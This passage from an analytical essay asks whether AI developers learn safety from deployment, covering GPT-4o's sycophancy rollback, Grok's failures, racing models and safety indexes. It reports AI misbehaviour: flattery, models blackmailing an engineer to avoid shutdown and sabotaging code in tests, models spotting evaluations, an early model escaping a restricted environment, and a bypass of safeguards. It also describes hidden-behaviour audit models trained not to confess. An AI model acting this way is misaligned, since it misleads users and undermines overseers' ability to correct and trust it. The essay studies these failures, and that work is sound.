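Users can also reveal faults that a developer did not know to look for. For *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used AI models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behavior in these conversations as in others. In one, a user asked for a program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, but the request was ambiguous and the program deleted entire rows. The fault became obvious only when the user ran the program and complained.

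The search works less well for failures that users enjoy. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Over the weekend, the company decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and it began withdrawing the update on April 28.

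OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. The automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticized OpenAI for releasing the update despite recognized problems, when the company's own rules for its models prohibited sycophancy.

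A limited deployment had falsely reassured OpenAI because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like sycophantic replies. Earlier use had probably also helped cause the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI deliberately let users influence the model in this way, whereas the user influence that Corrêa and colleagues studied was unplanned.

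The public release made the problem clear within days, which supports the first two premises. It gives weaker support to the fifth, because the testers had already noticed something wrong. Testing specifically for sycophancy, or paying more attention to the testers, might have prevented the release.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even minor updates. These changes address the causes it had identified, but it published the plans four days after starting the rollback, too soon to show whether the changes would last.

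The later simulation studies also don't settle whether sycophancy came back. Sheahan and Carroll tracked 19 kinds of misbehavior, including encouraging emotional reliance, but had no separate category for sycophancy. A model could therefore become more flattering without much change in any of the published rates. The rollback removed a bad update, but it is much harder to confirm that OpenAI has lastingly improved how it judges new ones.

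### Anthropic's work on sycophancy

Anthropic applied what it learned about sycophancy from real use to a later model and measured the result. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations, of which about 38,000 were requests for personal advice from different users. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these requests, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back against Claude's answers, compared with 9 percent when they did not.

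The researchers identified the ways users pushed back and trained Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on artificial conversations they wrote to imitate them. They tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, and it also improved on other kinds of personal advice.

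This case meets the third premise better than OpenAI's does, because Anthropic checked the next model for the fault it had tried to correct. But the new models also differed in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training "without a counterfactual." They also chose test conversations in which older models had failed. That favors a new model with different weaknesses, even if it is no less sycophantic in general.

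Anthropic needed real conversations to learn how often Claude gave in to pressure and what kind of pressure caused it. It might have discovered the general problem without them, because OpenAI's rollback a year earlier had shown developers that sycophancy was worth testing for.

### Grok's repeated failures

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also said that it learns from public use. Its chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X, so its failures rarely stay hidden. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's standing instructions. There had been an earlier sign of trouble in February, when users found that someone had manipulated Grok so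 that it would not name Musk as a spreader of misinformation, as PolitiFact recounted.

After the May incident, xAI made Grok's instructions public. Less than two months later, it added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler," according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI removed the instruction and said in a statement carried by CBS News that "thanks to the millions of users on X" it could quickly find and correct such problems. It later apologized and blamed outdated code for making Grok too easily influenced by extremist posts on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

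Public use exposed both failures quickly, and publishing the instructions probably helped outsiders see what had changed in July. But after the first failure, xAI did not adopt practices that prevented the second. Its explanation for the May failure, that one person had made an unauthorized change, may have made this harder. The obvious remedy for that problem is to control who can edit the instructions, which does not stop a harmful change that the company has approved.

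Musk and his company had learned from users' conversations how Grok behaved, but they used that knowledge to change its politics. When Grok said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, Musk complained that it was "parroting legacy media." The July update told Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased.

xAI then had trouble with images. In the summer of 2025 it introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, and people went on to use it to undress pictures of women. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported that the practice continued after X announced restrictions on January 14. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot. It still made such images at times,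 even when they told it that the people shown had not consented. The restrictions had achieved something, however, since Grok's public account no longer produced "the same flood" of images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

In November 2026 two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies, alleging that they avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). They also allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims. If they are true, xAI could have foreseen the danger without releasing Grok to millions of users.

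The contrast between Grok and the other cases partly reflects who described them. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the accounts of their own failures, and most of those accounts end with an improvement. Journalists, outside researchers and state officials supplied most of the evidence about Grok. If a developer has 20 failures, makes lasting corrections for 5 of them and writes only about those 5, its readers will see a perfect record of learning, even though the developer failed to learn from the other 15.

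### Learning without a release

Developers also learn a great deal from experiments that involve no users. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude behaved this way and tested remedies. It concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, which had not prepared it to act on its own with tools.

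The researchers then measured the benefit of teaching reasons by training copies of the same model on different material. Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehavior from 22 to 15 percent, or to about 3 percent if the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons. Examples of the AI advising a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of examples that explained the AI's reasons and contained about 28 times as much text.

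The researchers could also test which parts of their method mattered. In the best version, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match its constitution. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19 times higher. The copies started out the same and differed only in their training, so the researchers had the counterfactual that Anthropic lacked in its study of sycophancy. Between ordinary releases, a developer changes too many things at once to tell which one made the next model safer.

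Experiments continue to reveal new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes advanced models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in test scenarios. Earlier corrections had evidently not covered everything, but developers could learn this without anyone being defrauded.

Such experiments are limited because the situations are invented, and models can often detect this. In the alignment tests that Williams and colleagues examined, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, depending on the type of test, compared with only 0.018 percent of real conversations. A model that behaves well in an experiment may therefore behave worse in use, and even an accurate experiment can't show how often users will create the conditions for a failure. A developer needs records of real use to learn that, whether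 from its own staff, its customers or someone else's users.

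## Which AI developers release first, and why

A developer can study real use of its models only after it lets people use them, so what developers learn depends partly on who releases first. Some have released late because their safeguards weren't ready, and others because they were more cautious than their rivals. The developers that deploy will look better than the rest if the unready ones wait, but worse if the cautious ones do.

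### Safeguards as a condition of release

Many safety frameworks are based on if-then commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of Anthropic's framework, describes the basic form, in which a developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying deployment or development if necessary.

A developer that keeps such a commitment creates positive selection by rule. Its public models will have strong safeguards even if it has learned nothing from deployment. Similarly, members of the US Voluntary Protection Programs have few injuries because employers with many injuries can't join.

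In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, the model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities in internal tests. An early version had also escaped from a restricted environment and emailed the supervising researcher to say so. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 vetted partners, who used the model to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need much stronger safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

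Anthropic first tried new safeguards on the less dangerous Claude Opus 4.7, as planned in the announcement that Willison quotes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Safeguards made this release possible, but deploying Opus 4.7 may have improved them. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic learned from users of Opus 4.7 and how much it would have worked out anyway.

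Others can challenge or override a developer's decision that its safeguards are good enough. The day after the release, someone published a technique that allegedly got around Fable 5's controls. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities. On June 12 the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers.

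Anthropic later resumed general releases but stopped again in November, when its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). If a rival keeps releasing models, it will gain more deployment experience than Anthropic, even if its safety measures are no better.

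These rules help better-governed developers release first only while developers keep them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures in place. The Next Web reports that the new policy commits the company only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally near certain danger thresholds. The rules also apply mainly to dangerous capabilities, so a developer with a weak model can release it with few safeguards.

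### Caution as a reason to wait

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business, describes how the chatbot's developers asked to release it, at least in a limited form. Executives refused because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Two of its main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in late 2021 and founded a company that released chatbots the following year.

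Weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google's leaders still said they had to move "conservatively" because of the company's size and the risk to its reputation, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. But Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's success set off a "code red" inside Google. By February 2023 the company was preparing to release its own chatbot, Bard, and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect.

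This looks like negative selection, in which the more careful developer releases later. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said the internal version was "a lot more toxic," according to PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI*. If Google waited because it couldn't make its chatbot safe enough, it lacked safety capacity, and the delay is an example of positive selection. Google also had a search-advertising business to protect, so it may have waited to avoid embarrassment, which a company can do without being good at preventing harm.

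Anthropic's first delay is a clearer case of negative selection. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei later said on a podcast, quoted by NDTV, that the company had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. It was worried more about how rivals would react than about faults in Claude.

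Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may not have slowed other developers. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter estimated a roughly 30 percent chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

Decisions like these may also influence where people choose to work. Two people who wanted Google to release a chatbot left because it refused, and they later released one elsewhere. If this happens often, cautious developers will become more cautious and bold ones bolder, for reasons unrelated to what they learn from users.

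### A race that rewards taking less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

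A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and that all n teams start with the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of εse/µ. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

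s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more

With two fully hostile teams (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, s drops to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80 percent. The table shows results from the researchers' formulas for these cases and for two less hostile teams, all with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
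|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger. A higher µ also reduces it, because precautions then reduce a team's chance of winning by less. More surprisingly, teams that know nothing about capabilities are the safest.

A later model suggests that secrecy can also do harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and finds that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't capture this effect because its teams choose only once.

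In this model, the most capable team always wins the race. When teams know only their own capability, each chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), where c is its capability, n is the number of teams, and e is their hostility to each other, with 1 meaning fully hostile. Two fully hostile teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 would choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.2, leaving them with scores (capability minus safety) of 0.4 and 0.2. The winner is twice as careful as the loser because a stronger team can take more precautions and still win. A researcher who compared the two would find positive selection, even though the race had made both teams much more dangerous.

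Negative selection requires some teams to care more about safety than others, and the model leaves out such differences. If the stronger team in the example insisted on complete safety, its score would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The weaker team would win with its score of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent.

The model also covers a single race with one outcome, so nobody in it can learn from a release. It can show why competition might make developers less careful, but not whether they later learn from experience to take more care.

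Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people race each other in pairs. In each round, a safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

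The researchers' registered predictions failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, the strongest predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Google's rushed release of Bard fits both patterns.

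The winners of these races tended to make more unsafe moves than the losers. All players had the same abilities, so only risk-taking could put one ahead. So whether the more careful AI developers release first or last may depend on whether developers differ more in skill or in willingness to take risks.

### Money and law as common causes

A rich developer can pay for both product launches and safety staff. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That month it also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others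 from the teams that build its models. A small developer might not have 100 people to move, even if it had learned a lot from its users.

Money isn't enough, though. Meta and Google are both much richer than Anthropic, and both score lower in the Future of Life Institute's index.

Laws can link deployment to safety practices too, because they put the heaviest duties on large developers:

| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
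|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
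| EU AI Act | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally those trained on more than 10^25 operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks and report serious incidents |

A law that applies only above a revenue threshold can make it look as though developers learn to govern AI by deploying it. Suppose a developer releases a popular model, passes $500 million in revenue and then publishes its first safety framework because California requires it to. Deployment led to the framework by raising the developer's revenue above the threshold, but a legislature could require the same framework of developers that have released nothing.

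If a law's threshold is instead based on computing power, a developer with enough money to train a very large model will fall under the law and will probably also attract many users. Its wealth then explains both its legal duties and its deployment. In either case, a study that compared developers' published frameworks without accounting for these laws would overestimate how much developers learn from experience.

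### What the cross-developer indexes measure

Two indexes compare developers' practices directly. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Scores use the US grading scale, where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

| Developer | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Completed the institute's survey |
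|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Small changes in score can change a grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by scoring 0.02 points below the 2.3 cutoff. The order among the leaders also gives little support to either explanation of who releases first, because OpenAI released its chatbot before Anthropic and Google did and now ranks between them.

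The index partly measures how much companies disclose. Its largest area is information sharing, with 10 of the 37 indicators, and the experts relied mainly on public material and the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported which companies did not respond to the survey, and the five that did respond are the top five in the index. If responding were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Responding may have raised a company's score, or companies with better practices may have been more willing to respond.

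The experts' views may also matter. Axios pointed out that several are prominent critics of advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalizes models with public weights, whose users can add their own safety controls.

The other index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), measures transparency rather than safety. It scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, such as how they obtain training data and how their models are used. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, which scored 41 on average. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

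The average transparency score had fallen by 17 points in a year, though it was still 4 points higher than in 2023. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. The researchers had made several indicators stricter, so the drop may not accurately measure how much the companies' openness changed. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

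Six companies have appeared in all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and their ranking almost reversed between 2023 and 2025. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, while AI21 and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to the top two. All six gained deployment experience in those years, so experience alone can't explain why some rose and others fell.

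Business models seem to matter more. Companies that sell only to other businesses were much more transparent than those that also serve consumers, and developers that release their weights publicly scored higher on average than those that don't. Public indexes may also increasingly miss much important disclosure. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have developers share information privately.

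Even a perfect index would cover too few developers. Suppose a researcher ranks seven of them by their experience of deployment and by their safety practices. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of developers and D is the sum of the squared differences between each developer's two ranks. With seven developers, ρ has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so D can be at most 12. D is 12 if, for example, one developer is first in one ranking and fourth in the other, and the three it displaces each shift by one place (9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12).

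If the true correlation were 0.5, which is strong by the standards of the British survey of firms, a study of seven developers would fail to detect it more than 80% of the time. Even a correlation above 0.79 would not show whether deployment or good governance came first.

### Is Anthropic careful or racing?

Anthropic tops the AI Safety Index, but on November 18, 2026, the day before its shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. The Center also charged that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, weakened its safety policy in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

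*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signatories include safety researchers, advocates of open models and people who want AI built as fast as possible. These groups are unlikely to agree on what a safe AI company would do, so the number of signatures is weak evidence for any particular charge.

Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it creates a "Race to the Top." He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions only slow a team down. If precautions also attract good staff and customers, a careful developer could stay ahead, and competition would spread good practices instead of weakening them.

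Amodei admits that this strategy has a tension. A company has more influence over others when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. The evidence that this influence works is mostly Amodei's own account of recruitment, while four leading developers have weakened their pause commitments, which suggests that bad practices spread too. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Similar reasoning leads every team in the racing model to cut its precautions.

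A defender of the new policy argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if-then commitments, which had escape clauses, were always meant to lead to regulation more than to voluntary pauses. That makes the change less of a betrayal, but it also means outsiders should never have relied on the commitments to delay a dangerous release.

Costly decisions are better evidence of care than statements. Anthropic gave up a chance to release the first popular chatbot in 2022 and kept Mythos Preview from most customers. It also refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk. The November delay is harder to interpret. It came 12 days after the coalition's statement, although Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent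 when the market opened, so investors evidently didn't expect the six-week delay to cost the company much.

In 2022 and April 2026, Anthropic held back models that were ahead of what the public could use. When it loosened its policy in February 2026, it cited competitors that were moving ahead. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment seemed to behave similarly, taking fewer risks when they were ahead and more when they were behind. A few decisions can't establish that Anthropic follows this pattern, but if it does, its conduct while leading is a poor guide to what it would do if a rival overtook it.

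## How the claim could be tested on AI developers

There are too few AI developers, and each changes too much at once, for comparisons between whole companies to show whether deployment teaches safety. A test could instead compare products, releases and safeguards, which are more numerous and are sometimes deployed while others are delayed. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used such comparisons to measure a developer's own safety capacity. The closest, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), studied a suspension and a limited release of Anthropic's models, but they measured what changed for users rather than what Anthropic learned.

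### A score that does not count deployment

The test first needs a measure of safety capacity that a developer can't raise just by releasing more models. An examiner could hide failures in a model and record what share of them the developer finds, how long the fixes take, and whether each fix holds on the next model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) showed that detection can be scored this way. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and taught them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary chat and in 58 percent with the best extra tool. This improvement did not require the public to use the models.

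The score also depends on how researchers plant the failure. The best tool found up to 87 percent of behaviors that models had learned from written descriptions. It hardly helped with models that had learned from example conversations and been trained harder not to confess. If an examiner planted easier failures in a later round, the score would rise even if the developer had learned nothing, so each round needs new failures of equal difficulty.

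A more realistic test would use real failures. A government institute that found a fault in a developer's model could wait a few weeks before reporting it, to see whether the developer found it too. But waiting to report a dangerous fault would be irresponsible, so the test would cover only minor ones.

The measure of how long developers take to fix failures must include those still open at the end of the study, recorded as unfixed, because dropping them would make slow developers look fast. To check whether a fix holds, the examiner should test the next model on new variants of the failure, in case the developer has only trained it to pass the old test.

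The test also needs a score that can still rise. Hua measured the share of programmers' code changes that became part of a project within seven days. That share was already about 93 percent before the model came out, and in a sample of 2,019 changes, the programmers who wrote them had accepted 95 percent themselves, so even a much better model could hardly have raised it.

A change of grader can also hide progress. In Zhang and Esposito (2026, *Reliability of AI Agents*), people scored 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent conducted over five months. Two reviewers' scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's total improvement of 0.53. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores leveled off even though the agent was improving. The researchers could correct for this only because both reviewers had scored the same batches.

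A developer could use such a score to test part of OpenAI's claim without releasing anything. It could run many copies of an AI investigator on the same planted failures and give half of them, chosen at random, records of how people used an earlier model. The difference in success rates between the two groups would show how much those records help investigators detect failures. The experiment would not measure the effects of anything else a launch changes, such as outside pressure.

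### Two product lines, one released

Suppose that a developer has a coding agent and an office agent, and that its staff find 50 percent of the failures planted in each. It releases the coding agent and keeps the office agent for internal use. Six months later they find 62 percent of new failures in the coding agent and 57 percent in the office agent. The difference-in-differences estimate is:

(62 − 50) − (57 − 50) = 5

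Public release seems to have added 5 points to what the developer would have learned anyway. But the two lines belong to one company, and the same four scores could arise in very different ways:

| What the launch did | Score both lines would have reached without it | Effect on released line | Effect on held-back line | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected only the released line | 57 | +5 | 0 | 5 |
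| Taught lessons that both teams used | 53 | +9 | +4 | 5 |
| Drew staff away from the held-back line | 60 | +2 | −3 | 5 |

The estimate is too low if the teams share lessons, and too high if the launch takes staff from the held-back line. In the second case, the table shows that the company's average score actually falls by half a point.

Developers do move staff like this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. The first scores would therefore have to come before such preparations. Researchers would also need to know who worked on which line, and would ideally have another held-back line that shared no staff with the released one.

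Chance is also a problem. With n independent planted failures per line in each round, and detection rates near 50 percent, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√n. With 100 failures, that is 10 percentage points, twice the size of a 5-point effect. The examiner would need about 3,000 failures per line in each round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect, whereas AuditBench has 56 models. A small study could detect only a large effect, unless it pooled many releases.

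### Why smaller units are better

A test could compare many releases, since *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, covers 375 from only four developers. Comparing releases within one company also controls for the company's lasting traits. Safeguards allow an even closer comparison, because a developer could deploy a new biology filter publicly while testing a new cybersecurity filter internally, on the same model in the same week.

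Still, 375 releases amount to far fewer than 375 independent trials, since a new head of safety or a budget cut affects everything a company releases. Single measurements are also unreliable. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. Researchers would therefore need several measurements before and after each release.

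Comparing small units also misses lessons that spread through the whole company. If a bad launch persuades a board to let safety staff stop releases, every product benefits, so a comparison between products won't detect the improvement.

Researchers may also run out of cases to compare against. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared programmers who used AI with colleagues who did not, after each of three releases of Claude models. In the months after the last release, only 36 programmers had even one month without recorded AI use. Similarly, a developer that releases everything it builds would leave researchers with no unreleased products to compare with the released ones.

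### Events that take the choice away from the developer

Developers normally release what they think is ready, so a released line may have been improving faster already. Four kinds of event could break that link:

| Event | What researchers could compare | Form of deployment tested |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in Europe | Detection of failures in mainly European languages and in other languages | Wider public release |
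| Suspension by a government | The suspended model and the developer's other models | Public release |
| Rollout in random order | Products that go first and products that wait | Internal, limited or public, as the developer chooses |
| Mandatory waiting period | Models that must wait and similar models that need not | Whatever use the rule forbids |

**European delays.** GovAI found that developers had delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. It attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, which has little to do with whether a developer can catch dangerous behavior. Some delays were long enough to study. Meta's chatbots, for example, reached the EU 18 months after they reached the United States, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

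But Meta was learning from American users in the meantime, so the delay could show only what Meta learns from adding European users. Meta also delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, so the results would apply more to Meta than to other developers. Some delays were also partial. Programmers in the EU could build on Claude 3 Opus immediately, even though its web app arrived there 71 days late.

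GovAI found no delays to public releases in the first five months of 2026. TechRound reported that in June, Apple withheld its new Siri AI from the EU, citing a competition law. That reason is unrelated to safety, but Apple built the product on models developed jointly with Google, so the two companies would share any lessons from deploying it.

Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy concerns, and *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian programmers with French and Portuguese ones before, during and after the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell only briefly, because Italians got around the ban. Researchers could also have used the ban to study OpenAI, by comparing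 how well it caught failures in Italian and in French. But OpenAI kept its users everywhere else, so the ban probably did little to reduce what it learned.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was more complete, because it covered every customer for 19 days. Hua followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used only the weaker Opus 4.8. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of code changes that were accepted by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

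The suspension is a good natural experiment on the programmers, who had no say in it, but a poor one on Anthropic, because the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the government worked with the company throughout. A researcher who compared Fable 5 with Anthropic's other models would credit the suspension with an improvement that Amazon's report and government pressure probably caused. The episode shows that a developer can fix a known fault while no customer is using the model, although outsiders had to find the fault first.

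*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes two randomized trials that Meta ran on its own engineers to check whether an AI tool that suggests code changes made reviews slower. Some measures got worse in the first trial, so Meta changed how the tool worked for its users, and the second trial found no such problem. Meta learned from this limited internal use, but about efficiency rather than dangerous behavior.

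Randomly assigning users to a product shows how it affects them. To measure what the developer learns from releasing products, the developer would have to randomly choose which of several products that had passed its safety checks to release first. With six products, three of them released early, there are 20 possible choices. Even the clearest result, in which the three early products improved most, would occur by luck 5 percent of the time. With ten products, five of them released early, there are 252 possible choices, so a clear result would be much more convincing.

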